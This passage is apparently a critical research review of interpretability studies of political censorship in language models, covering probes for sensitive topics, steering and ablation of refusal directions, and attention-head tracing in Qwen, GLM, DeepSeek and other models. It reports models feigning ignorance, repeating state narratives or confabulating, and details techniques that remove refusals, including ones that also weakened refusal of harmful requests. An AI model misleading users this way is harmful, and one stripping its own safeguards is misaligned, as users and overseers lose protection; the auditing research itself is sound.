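The held-out-topic test is stricter because each fold contains one topic and its controls, so a probe trained on questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping, Hong Kong and COVID might have to classify questions about Tibet. Memorising a name such as "Tiananmen" wouldn't help. Frank found accuracies at the best layer of each of eight models ranging from 93.8% in DeepSeek-R1 to 100% in GLM-Z1-9B and two Qwen3.5 models. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up study of how detection leads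 to refusal, reports that accuracy falls to chance on this test too when the labels are shuffled.

These percentages come from very few prompts. Frank lists folds of two to eight prompts, and the Hong Kong and COVID folds each have only one sensitive question and one control. But the listed sizes add up to 24 prompts instead of 48, and a fold of eight can't produce the 94% Frank reports for Tiananmen in two models. If the folds were really twice as large, 94% would be 15 correct answers out of 16. In that case, Qwen3-8B's average of 97.9% reflects one mistake in 48 prompts, and DeepSeek-R1's 93.8% reflects three or four.

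Differences between models are therefore hard to interpret. Frank suggests that training GLM-Z1 to reason sharpened its representation of political topics, since it scored 100% and GLM-4 scored 94.8%. But that difference amounts to only four or five prompts, and it comes from a single pair of models.

Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results, but this can't explain the whole effect. The best of 12 independent guessing probes would typically score a little over 60%, and the best of 12 layers would typically score less because neighbouring layers are similar. The choice does matter for some models, as Frank showed by averaging over a range of middle and later layers fixed in advance.

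| Model | Best layer | Average over the fixed range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 78.8% |

*Accuracy on held-out topics, from Frank. The other four models' averages were within 6 points of their best layer.*

The layer with the highest probe accuracy may not be the most informative. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was about five points higher on the second.

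### What the held-out topics have in common

The held-out-topic test shows that the probe found something shared by several sensitive topics and absent from their controls. Frank concludes that the models represent a general concept of political sensitivity. But a probe that only detected whether a question was about China could do just as well, because the controls concern other places. *How Alignment Routes*, for example, pairs a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989, and the question of whether Xi Jinping is a dictator with the same question about Vladimir Putin.

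Shuffled labels can't expose this shortcut, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection with China as well as with political sensitivity. A probe that relies on either will drop to 50% accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism of Hewitt and Liang's random tags. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe can beat a control like this and still rely on another shortcut.

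One remedy is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state out of a model's written reasoning will work. Success depends partly on how early the state occurs in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the state's position. The controls therefore shuffle the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, so they had learned something besides position.

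The equivalent for censorship is to take the controls from Chinese topics that the model discusses freely, such as railways or Tang dynasty poetry. If the probe still detected a suppressed topic that was left out of its training data, the case for a concept narrower than "China" would be much stronger.

### Four levels of evidence

Frank sorts probe evidence into four levels and argues that researchers who claim a model "encodes" a concept should state which level their evidence reaches.

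| Level | Test | What could still explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The probe splits the prompts it learned from | Having far fewer prompts than dimensions |
| Generalisation | The probe classifies a topic it hasn't seen | Anything else the sensitive topics share, such as China |
| Intervention | Removing the direction changes the model's answers | Damage to something else the answers depend on |
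| Analysis of failures | The errors after removal show what the direction carried | Different mechanisms that produce the same errors |

*The levels and tests are from Frank.*

Frank acknowledges that the food and technology probes resemble Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in concept, and cites selectivity as one motivation for the four levels. Control tasks help with separation and generalisation because they test whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the hidden states. They can't show whether the model uses that information to produce its answer; that requires an intervention. For instance, a probe might detect a question's length from the hidden states even if length has no effect on whether the model refuses.

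The errors a model makes after an intervention can be more informative than the change in its refusal rate. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often described the wrong historical event. This suggests that the direction carried factual information as well as a cue to censor.

Passing a higher level doesn't guarantee passing the ones below it. Intervening on a direction built only from questions about Tiananmen might stop refusals on Tiananmen, even if the direction doesn't identify any other sensitive topic. The direction would then pass the intervention test for that topic but fail the generalisation test. An auditor can use the first test to find what controls this refusal and the second to find how far the same mechanism extends.

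### Recognising a topic is not suppressing it

A model needs some representation of Tiananmen both to answer questions about it accurately and to refuse them because of their topic. A probe that detects the topic therefore doesn't show whether the model will answer frankly or refuse.

Frank's example is Yi-1.5-9B, which almost never refuses political questions. Frank's probes detected political content in Yi with high accuracy, and he concludes that post-training never gave the model a policy for acting on it. That may be right, but Yi is a weak example because Frank doesn't report the probe's accuracy on held-out topics for this model. The high accuracy may reflect only performance on the training data, where probes trained on shuffled labels also do well.

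Frank also judges censorship in Yi by refusals alone, so Yi's answers could have been slanted without Frank detecting it. Qwen3.5-4B didn't refuse any of Frank's 16 Chinese-language prompts either, yet an automated judge gave its answers the maximum score for repeating the Chinese government's narrative.

A probe's accuracy does not show how heavily a model censors its answers. On held-out topics, the probe for GLM-4-9B scored slightly higher (94.8%) than the one for the more censored DeepSeek-R1 (93.8%). Human raters found GLM's Chinese-language answers mostly accurate and DeepSeek-R1's mostly propaganda.

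The same mismatch appears within a single model. For *How Alignment Routes*, Frank asked Qwen3-8B eight questions on each of 15 Chinese political topics and had three other AI models classify the answers. Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong, but none on the other 13 topics. The three models classified all eight answers about Hong Kong and all eight about the origins of COVID as factual.

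Yet Frank's held-out-topic test included Hong Kong and COVID as sensitive topics. At Qwen3-8B's best layer, the probe's only errors were on Xinjiang, so it must have labelled every question about Hong Kong and COVID as sensitive. The two experiments used different questions, but they suggest that the probe also labels as sensitive some subjects on which the model answers freely. An auditor who used the probe to list censored topics would wrongly include some of these subjects.

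Suppression may affect the probe accuracies after all. The two models whose accuracy fell sharply when Frank averaged over the fixed range of layers, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, also had the lowest scores for repeating the government's narrative in Chinese. Perhaps training a model to censor makes it distinguish sensitive topics more clearly in its middle layers. But four of the eight models are Alibaba's Qwen models, which may separate these topics well for unrelated reasons, such as having more Chinese text in their training data. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would be a better test, because it would show whether accuracy rises when the suppression appears.

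### What is the detector responding to?

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, as tests on harmful requests show. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were above 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets but mostly failed on other collections of malicious prompts. One probe for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 99.2% to 10.5% accuracy, which means it labelled nearly nine in ten malicious prompts as harmless.

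Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes still labelled most of these prompts as malicious. Accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers paraphrased them, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program.

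Frank's probes are less prone to this problem because each sensitive question has a control with a similar form. Wang and colleagues took their malicious and harmless prompts from separate datasets, so a probe could tell them apart by style. But words such as "Chinese" or "Party" could still recur across Frank's sensitive topics. A simple check would be to train a classifier that only counts words and test it on the same held-out topics. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, classifiers of this kind mostly scored above 95% on familiar datasets without using a language model's hidden states.

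The political signal in Qwen3-8B seems to depend on more than keywords. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, Frank found that the same keyword gave different scores at layer 16 depending on the rest of the prompt. The score alone did not determine how the model would respond.

Replacing the names in a question with placeholders would show how much a model's refusals depend on keywords. A question about soldiers firing on students in a capital city in 1989 identifies Tiananmen without naming it. If the model still refused, it might have inferred the topic, or it might be reacting to a type of question, such as those about government violence against protesters. Comparable questions about other countries, also with placeholders, would help distinguish these explanations.

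Suppression could also extend beyond Chinese subjects. Training on answers about Taiwan and Tibet might teach a model a broad rule about separatism, which it could then apply to Catalonia, a region of Spain with a large independence movement. An auditor working from a list of topics censored in China could easily miss this, because Catalonia would not be on the list.

A slanted answer about Catalonia wouldn't by itself prove over-generalisation, since the model could have learned the position directly from its pretraining text. Testing the base model would help here too, because a slant that was there before post-training can't come from an over-generalised censorship rule.

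An auditor therefore needs to measure the boundary of a suppressed topic, using a list of names only as a starting point. For Tibet, four kinds of question could separate the main possibilities: Tibetan independence, Tibetan geography, Catalan independence and Catalan geography. If the model distorts its answers on both independence movements but not on geography, the suppressed topic is separatism. If it distorts both kinds of answer about Tibet and neither about Catalonia, the topic is Tibet. If it distorts only answers about Tibetan independence, the topic is the combination of the two. Each kind needs many questions in varied wording, because Frank's early screen used only eight prompts and gave a misleading result.

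The auditor can then record the probe's score on the same questions. If the probe gives high scores to questions about Tibetan geography that the model answers normally, it is detecting the topic of Tibet, and the auditor can't use it to mark where the suppression begins.

Over-generalisation would also affect the choice of controls. Frank uses Tibet and Western Sahara as a matched pair. If a model repeated China's position on separatism everywhere, it would slant its answers on both, and the comparison would understate the suppression. Frank's automated judge rated answers to the foreign parallels as neutral in every model, including Qwen3.5-9B, so these models may not have over-generalised in this way. But the judge was scoring support for the Chinese government's narrative, which is easier to overlook in an answer that never mentions China. Before using a question as a control, an auditor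 needs to check that the model answers it accurately.

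## Does removing the direction bring back accurate answers?

Changing a model's hidden states along the right direction can make it refuse far fewer sensitive questions. But a model that stops refusing may still deflect, repeat the government's position or describe the wrong event. Most researchers who have tried this method counted only refusals, and the experiments that also checked facts give weak and conflicting evidence.

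### How steering differs from ablation

Steering adds the same push to every hidden state:

h' = h + a·k·v

Here v is the unit vector pointing from answered prompts towards refused ones, k is a fixed scale, and a is the strength the researcher chooses. A negative a pushes the model away from refusing. The push repeats for each token the model writes.

In the earlier worked example, refused prompts averaged 7 along the direction and answered prompts averaged 1. Ablation sets the component to 0 for every prompt, which is close to the answered average here. If the averages had been 27 and 21, 0 would have been far from both. Steering with k = 3 and a = −2 adds −6 to the component, which moves the refused average from 7 to 1. It also moves the answered average from 1 to −5, so questions the model already handled well may end up with unusual activations.

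Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, reduce this problem by moving every hidden state to a neutral point before pushing it:

h' = h − ((h − o)·v)v + a·k·v

The neutral point o is the average hidden state for prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. The middle term removes the state's component along the direction, measured from o, and the last term adds the push. The constant k is chosen so that a = 1 corresponds to a clearly refused prompt. In the example, if the neutral point is at 4, then k is 3, and setting a = −1 puts every prompt at 1.

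When Cyberey and Evans removed the refusal signal by setting a to zero, the probability that the models refused harmful requests was around one half. Removing the refusal direction therefore doesn't necessarily switch refusal off.

### Better estimates of the direction

A plain difference in means gives every refused prompt the same weight, even if the model refuses one prompt every time and another only slightly more often than not. Cyberey and Evans instead give each prompt x a refusal score:

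c(x) = Σ p(s|x) f(s)

The sum runs over possible openings s of the model's reply. The probability of each opening is p(s|x), and f(s) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. They then calculate a weighted average over the refused prompts:

u_refuse = Σ c(x)(h(x) − o) / Σ c(x)

A prompt with a score of 1 counts twice as much as one with a score of 0.5. The same calculation on the answered prompts gives u_answer. Scaling both vectors to length one and subtracting u_answer from the first gives the weighted mean difference.

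Cyberey and Evans built and tested this direction on harmful and harmless requests, so their success rates don't apply to political questions. For those questions, they used a separate vector that controls whether DeepSeek models skip their visible reasoning, and they gave examples of its effects instead of measuring accuracy.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, applied the weighted method to political refusals and added a correction for ordinary variation. Their ridge mean difference starts from the plain difference between the two averages:

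Δ = μ_refuse − μ_answer

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

In the formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the answered prompts' hidden states, a table showing how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers vary together. I is the identity matrix. Dividing w by its length gives the direction.

Suppose the refused and answered averages differ by 4 in each of two dimensions. Among answered prompts, the two dimensions vary independently, with a variance of 7 in the first and 1 in the second. With λ = 1, the formula gives w = (4/8, 4/2) = (0.5, 2). The second dimension gets four times the weight of the first because a gap of 4 is more informative where answered prompts vary less.

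λ keeps the result stable, as in the formula for probes. A few hundred prompts can't vary along every dimension of a large hidden state, so the measured variance along some directions is zero, and without λ the formula would divide by zero.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart, uses almost the same formula. However, the direction that best separates two groups isn't always the best one to push along. If normal hidden states barely vary along a direction, even small shifts along it are easy to detect, but pushing the model along it can produce states that rarely occur in normal use.

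### Steering a large Qwen model

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus work for Multiverse Computing, which sells compressed versions of language models. The company has a commercial interest in showing that it can remove restrictions from Chinese models without making them less capable or less safe.

Their main test used Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They measured refusals on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers.

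García-Ferrero and colleagues estimated each direction from two training sets. The smaller one contrasts 579 sensitive prompts with 562 ordinary questions about China, so a direction that represented only that topic wouldn't separate the two groups. The larger set has 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 ordinary ones, including mathematics, programming and general conversation.

| Estimator | Sensitive prompts refused, small set | Harmful requests refused, small set | Sensitive prompts refused, large set | Harmful requests refused, large set |
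|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.35% | 99% | 92.35% | 99% |
| Mean difference | 33.24% | 81% | 58.82% | 92% |
| Ridge mean difference | 27.06% | 82% | 67.07% | 86.87% |
| Weighted mean difference | 55.00% | 91% | 33.73% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge mean difference | 47.35% | 90% | 23.82% | 99% |

*Refusal rates for Qwen3-Next-80B, from García-Ferrero and colleagues. "Small set" and "large set" are the prompts used to estimate the direction.*

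In the best case, steering cut refusals of sensitive prompts from 314 to 81 out of 340, while the model still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests. This is strong evidence that political refusals in this model can be reduced separately from refusals of harmful requests.

It is much less clear which estimator is best. The ridge correction lowered political refusals in three of the four comparisons and raised them in the fourth. Weighting helped with the large training set and hurt with the small one. An automatic search chose the strength and the number of layers separately for each estimator, so a lower refusal rate could reflect those choices more than a better direction.

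García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that the weighted methods did well on the large set because they could use a good neutral point. This can't explain much of the weighted ridge result, because the neutral point cancels when one average is subtracted from the other:

(m_refuse − o) − (m_answer − o) = m_refuse − m_answer

In the paper's printed formula, the neutral point o still affects the covariance, but only because it is subtracted from the average and not from the individual hidden states, which looks like a slip. The neutral point could also have mattered in the repositioning step, but the automatic search never selected that option.

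The test prompts were also similar to the training prompts. Many prompts in both sets came from one public collection, whose creators wrote seed prompts and had a model generate more like them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction works on a sensitive topic missing from the training set.

García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable because some of the prompts could incite insurrection or carry severe legal risks. They describe the 23.82% result as full removal, but by their standard the steered model may be answering some prompts it should refuse.

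In two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, the weighted ridge method reduced political refusals from 81.47% to 34.71% in the reasoning model and from 89.12% to 32.65% in the standard one. But it also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55% respectively.

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways, while the large model represents them separately. That is plausible, but the other seven combinations of estimator and training set weakened refusals of harmful requests in the large model too. The automatic search chose its settings without measuring those refusals, so the 99% result may be partly luck. Testing several estimators on the small models would help show whether size is the cause.

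The large model kept most of its general abilities. With the best-performing method, its scores on school mathematics, instruction following and health questions changed by about half a percentage point or less. Its programming score fell from 95.73% to 93.90%, a difference of three problems out of 164. Its philosophy score fell from 72.95% to 69.54%, and its engineering score from 76.88% to 67.70%. The substantial loss in engineering is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of performance as near the baseline. The small models' scores stayed close to their original values.

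### What counts as an answer

The judge used a broad definition of refusal, with twelve categories that include propaganda, denial of well-known events, feigned ignorance and gibberish. This is a strength of the study because the measured refusal rate should have stayed high if steering had only replaced apologies with state-aligned answers.

But the judge was also told not to consider whether an answer was factually correct, so an answer that addresses the question but invents the details can count as a success. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that they measured refusal, not accuracy.

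One of their examples shows that steering can make an answer far more informative but still partly false. Before steering, Qwen3-Next-80B responded to a question about Tiananmen by suggesting "something more positive". Afterwards it gave a detailed timeline with many correct facts, including the declaration of martial law on 20 May and soldiers firing on crowds. But it also wrongly listed Chen Ziming among the notable victims. Chen was a dissident whom the authorities jailed after the crackdown, and he died of cancer in 2014.

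The evidence for a different kind of intervention has the same gap. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove all political content from the hidden states with a method called LEACE. It changes them as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can detect the chosen concept in the training data.

With two groups of prompts, LEACE measures each state's position using a direction corrected for ordinary variation, much like the ridge method. It then shifts the states along the plain difference in means, rather than along the detector direction, so that the two groups have the same average.

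Yadav and colleagues fitted LEACE on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 about taboo subjects outside politics. They then measured refusals on a set of political prompts covering several countries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63.06% of these prompts before the erasure and 14.89% after. For OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate fell from 20.95% to 9.36%.

These results suggest that Llama's refusals depended heavily on recognising a prompt as political. They also show that political refusals aren't limited to Chinese models. However, Yadav and colleagues didn't check the new answers for accuracy, and their refusal rate leaves out irrelevant or nonsensical replies. That could matter because the same erasure made LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, fail on every input. Erasing an unrelated concept from Llama would have shown how much of the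 drop in its refusal rate came from general damage to the model.

### Two more accurate answers out of 32

Frank had human raters code 96 answers from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini. Each of three conditions supplied 32 answers: unmodified models, models with the political direction ablated, and models with the harmful-request direction ablated.

| Type of answer | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Harmful-request direction ablated |
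|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

*Answers out of 32, calculated from the percentages in Frank. One unmodified answer falls outside these categories.*

With the political direction removed, accurate answers rose only from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers out of 32. That could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for Frank's conclusion that removing the direction makes these models answer correctly.

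The improvement was also not specific to the political direction. The number of accurate or partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 when Frank ablated the political direction, and to 25 when he ablated the harmful-request direction. Which answers count as partly factual is also uncertain, since two raters agreed only moderately on that category (a kappa of 0.46).

This test could show little about removing suppression because the models showed little of it on these prompts. Only six of the 32 original answers were evasive, and nearly half were already accurate. The models' Chinese answers would have been a harder test, since human raters found propaganda in most of DeepSeek-R1's and evasion in most of Phi-4-mini's.

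### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B was a better test because it normally refused questions about Tiananmen. When Frank ablated its political direction, the model stopped refusing but gave wrong answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party.

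Of the 96 answers, one (about 1%) was accurate, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% were generic filler and 19% were incoherent. Frank reports a confabulation rate of 72% and describes it as wrong events and wrong dates. Those two categories add up to only 59%, so the 72% must include the filler.

Frank's explanation is that the direction carries both facts about the event and the cue to censor it, while the other three models store the two separately.

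The ablation itself suggests another explanation. Frank used this formula:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Ablation at strength α multiplies the component along v by (1 − α). Setting α to 1 would remove the component exactly, but Frank tested strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on Qwen3-8B. A strength of 8 multiplies the component by −7, so a prompt at 7 in the worked example would move to −49, whereas answered prompts average 1.

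An overshoot of that size could make a model confabulate even if it stores facts and censorship separately. The hidden state would no longer resemble the ones the model normally produces for a question about Tiananmen, and later layers might process it like a question about some other violent event. The 72% figure also pools answers from across the range of ablation strengths, including some at which the model was becoming incoherent, so we can't tell from it whether weaker ablation caused the same errors.

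Frank has one good piece of evidence against overshoot as the explanation. Ablating the harmful-request direction in the same model produced no wrong events, although 6% of those answers had a wrong date. If overshoot alone caused the wrong events, ablating either direction might produce them.

But the formula multiplies the existing component. Questions about Tiananmen probably have a much larger component along the political direction than along the harmful-request direction, so the same α would produce a much larger change along the political direction. A fair comparison would match the size of the change as well as α.

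The direction may also have been too specific to Tiananmen. Frank describes the direction that eliminated nearly all the Tiananmen refusals as single-topic. A difference in means built from Tiananmen questions points towards Tiananmen as a subject, so removing it could weaken any model's representation of that subject, not just Qwen3-8B's.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by setting α to exactly 1, or moving the component to the average for answered questions about China, and having human raters check the facts. Frank's explanation would be much more convincing if the model still described Pearl Harbor, while overshoot would be the likely cause if it described Tiananmen correctly. Suppressing a single learned feature in Qwen3-8B has already produced a more truthful answer, which gives some reason to expect a correct description.

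Frank repeated the experiment using one set of prompts to choose the ablation strength and another to measure its effect. At several layers, there were no refusals among the ten evaluation prompts at a strength of 2. But the unmodified model hadn't refused any either, so this replication doesn't show that ablation removes refusals.

### Do other directions have the same effect?

Frank's control directions (sentiment, formality and a random one) barely affected refusals in Qwen3-8B. Frank also tested them at six layers in each of four other models.

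| Model | Prompts | Refusals before ablation | Largest change from a control direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 2 | 2 |

*Numbers of answers, calculated from the percentages in Frank.*

The control directions had small effects in absolute terms, but DeepSeek-R1 refused only two prompts to begin with, so a change of two answers is as large as removing every refusal. In Phi-4-mini, a control direction raised refusals from three to seven. That is a change of four answers, though Frank calls it a single prompt flip. These two models refused too few prompts for the controls to be very informative.

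The most useful comparison is in Qwen3-8B, where ablating a political direction built from all eight topics in Frank's larger prompt set reduced refusals from 23.6% to about 18.4%. That is roughly four answers, only slightly more than the controls, which reduced refusals by at most two. This result conflicts with Frank's statement that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. For Qwen3-8B, that seems to be true only of the narrower Tiananmen direction.

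The random direction is an especially weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a hidden state usually has only a tiny component along a random direction, so even a large multiple of that component may barely change the state. A better control would add a random vector of the same length as the change made along the political direction. If the model kept refusing after that, the size of the change alone would clearly not explain the political direction's effect.

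### Changing the dose

Varying the size of a push gives more information than a single before-and-after comparison. If a direction helps control refusal, refusals should fall steadily as the push grows one way along it and rise as the push grows the other way.

Frank later ran this test on Qwen3-8B, using the 120 questions on 15 political topics described earlier. He subtracted multiples of a fixed vector, the average difference between sensitive and control prompts, instead of multiplying the component already present. Refusals on Tiananmen fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the multiple rose to 35.

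The curve is convincing for Tiananmen, but it rests on only eight prompts. These prompts produced eight of the nine refusals among the 120 questions before steering, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about removing refusals on other topics.

Human raters checked a sample of the AI judges' labels from across the experiment and found that the judges had missed some refusals. Correcting for this raised the estimated refusal rate over all doses from 4.7% to 7.9%. The raters didn't check each dose separately, so a few refusals may remain where the curve reaches zero.

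Frank also did the reverse, adding the vector while the model answered the matched control questions. This made Qwen3-8B refuse some questions it would normally answer, but the effect depended on the subject. At the highest dose, the model refused six of the eight controls for Xinjiang, six of the eight for internal Communist Party politics and four of the eight for internet censorship. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, though the judges described some of those answers as slanted.

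García-Ferrero and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered Qwen3-Next-80B towards refusal, using a direction estimated from questions about China. They tested it on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing. The model normally refused 25% of these questions. Steering raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in other refusals. When steering was strong enough to make the model refuse every political question, the model also refused most general prompts.

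Frank's dose experiment also bears on why Qwen3-8B confabulated. The AI judges labelled the model's answers under strong subtraction as direct and factual, whereas human raters in the earlier ablation experiment found almost no accurate answers from the same model. This gentler form of subtraction may have preserved the facts, which would support the overshoot explanation. But Frank treats these labels as exploratory, and nobody has checked whether the judges would notice if a fluent answer described the wrong event.

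## Which layers and components carry the suppression?

Steering and ablation change the whole hidden state, so they can show that a direction affects refusals but not which parts of the model produce that direction. Frank traced refusals in Qwen3-8B to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* (s314, 2026) instead attributes refusals in Qwen3.5-9B to the MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token.

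Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads followed by one MLP block. Every component reads the hidden state and adds its own list of numbers to it:

new state = old state + outputs of the 32 heads + output of the MLP block

The final hidden state is the token's starting state plus everything the components in the model's 36 layers add. Those layers contain 1,152 attention heads, and Frank used four methods to find the ones that matter for censorship.

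### Measuring what each head writes

Direct attribution measures how much a component's output pushes the model towards the words of a refusal. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the vector for "Sorry" is (3, 1), and the vector for "In", which opens an ordinary answer, is (1, 2). The difference, (2, −1), is the direction that favours refusing. If a head adds (2, 1) to the hidden state after a sensitive question, its push toward refusing is the dot product with that direction, 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. If it adds (1, 1) after the matched control, the push is 1. The head's attribution is the difference between the two pushes, 3 − 1 = 2.

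This method misses heads that act through other components. A head that adds (1, 2) gives a push of zero, but that addition could cause a later component to push strongly towards "Sorry".

Frank's most important head in Qwen3-8B, head 17 of layer 17, ranks 292nd of 1,152 by direct attribution, so an auditor who kept only the top hundred heads would have discarded it.

The ranking also depends on which words represent refusing and answering. Frank normally took the answer word from the model's reply to the control question. When he used "The" for every question, only two of the top five heads stayed the same. Head 17 of layer 17 ranked low whichever words he used, between 277th and 314th.

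### Changing one head along a direction

The second method applies the ablation formula to a single head's activation instead of the whole hidden state. Frank chose a direction, q, so that moving the activation along it shifts the hidden state as closely as possible along the political direction. He used a strength of 5, which reverses the component along q and makes it four times as large, instead of just removing it. His earlier ablations of Qwen3-8B also overshot.

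To measure the effect, Frank had the model write a short answer to the control question, then calculated how unlikely that answer was after the sensitive question, in nats per token. One extra nat per token means each token is about 2.7 times less likely. If changing a head made that answer more likely after the sensitive question, Frank counted that as evidence that the head steers the model away from answering normally.

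The strongest head by this measure was head 7 of layer 22. Changing it improved the score by 0.137 nats per token, which made each token about 15% more likely. Head 17 of layer 17 came sixth. Because q is tied to one political direction, this method can miss a head that influences censorship along another direction.

### Swapping a head's activation

The third method replaces a head's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. This avoids overshooting because the model produced the new values itself, though not together with the first prompt's other activations.

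Frank ran each swap both ways. Let ℓ(s) be how unlikely the control's answer is after the sensitive question, and ℓ(c) how unlikely it is after the control question. The gap is G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c), and the two measures are:

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / G

Frank averaged the numerator and denominator of each fraction separately over all the pairs before dividing. A single head responsible for the whole gap would score 100% on both measures. Head 17 of layer 17 scored 1.13% on necessity and 0.34% on sufficiency.

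These effects are very small. The gap seems to average about 5 nats per token, based on a calculation from Frank's significance test. Closing 1.13% of it would raise a token's probability from 1% to about 1.06%.

The effect is nevertheless consistent across the 120 prompt pairs. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' results 10,000 times, and none of the ten heads ever reached the combined score that head 17 of layer 17 had without the flips.

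Frank calls this head a gate because it has both necessity and sufficiency. He uses the term "amplifier" for a head with necessity but little sufficiency, since such heads seem to strengthen a signal they can't start. The three main amplifiers, two in layer 22 and one in layer 23, stayed the same when he repeated the analysis on sets of 24, 32 and 120 pairs.

Frank swapped only ten heads because the test takes about four runs of the model for each pair and each head. Ten heads and 120 pairs need roughly 4,800 runs, and all 1,152 heads would need over 550,000. He chose the ten heads that ranked highest when he changed heads along the political direction. The gate is therefore the strongest of those ten, and one of the other 1,142 heads could be stronger. Head 3 of layer 31, which ranked first in another of Frank's screens, wasn't among the ten.

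A more serious problem is that the scored text answers the control question. Frank's control for one question about Tiananmen is about the Berlin Wall, and an account of the Berlin Wall would be unlikely after the Tiananmen question even if the model censored nothing. A head that only carried the name of the event could therefore count as both necessary and sufficient.

Refusal can't explain most of the gap, since Qwen3-8B openly refused only nine of the 120 sensitive questions. Frank also found that the gate attends to the politically relevant word in sensitive questions and to ordinary punctuation in the controls. A censorship trigger would do this, but so would a head that picks out the subject of a question. Swapping the gate's activation between questions about two uncensored events, such as the Berlin Wall and Kent State, would help distinguish these explanations. If the effect were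 just as large, the head would probably be carrying the subject rather than a cue to censor.

### Knocking out the gate

The fourth method tests whether later heads depend on an earlier one. Frank set the gate's output to zero, reran the model and measured the direct attribution of six later heads.

Five of the six heads pushed less towards refusal, by 5% to 26%, though the 95% intervals for two of these declines barely exclude zero. The sixth head, in layer 22, shifted towards refusal, offsetting about 30% of the other heads' combined decline.

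Some of the weakening would happen whichever head Frank removed. On a smaller set of 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads from similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The gate's effect is therefore unusually large, but more than a third of it may not be specific to the gate.

A knockout can miss a real dependence if other components compensate for the loss. It can also show a false one, because removing a head changes how the model rescales its final hidden state, which slightly changes every head's attribution. When Frank knocked out the equivalent head in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the attributions of two earlier heads also changed by about 0.001 or less, although earlier heads can't depend on a later one. The two largest declines in Qwen3-8B were 0.028 and 0.020, but the smallest was only 0.002.

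### Other models

Frank also applied all four methods to Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Knocking out Phi's gate clearly weakened three of the five later heads he measured, left one roughly unchanged and strengthened the other. Knocking out Gemma's gate weakened two of three. These results suggest that the pattern isn't limited to Chinese models. Frank tested Phi on harmful requests, though, so the Phi result isn't a second case of political censorship.

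He screened nine more models without the knockout test. These and the first three models include four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

| Family | Sizes | Depth of the top head in the swap test | Largest effect of changing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | 50% and 90% | 1.015 and 0.129 |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B and 14B | 33% and 79% | 1.422 and 0.083 |
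| Qwen3 | 8B and 32B | 47% and 88% | 0.137 and 0.105 |
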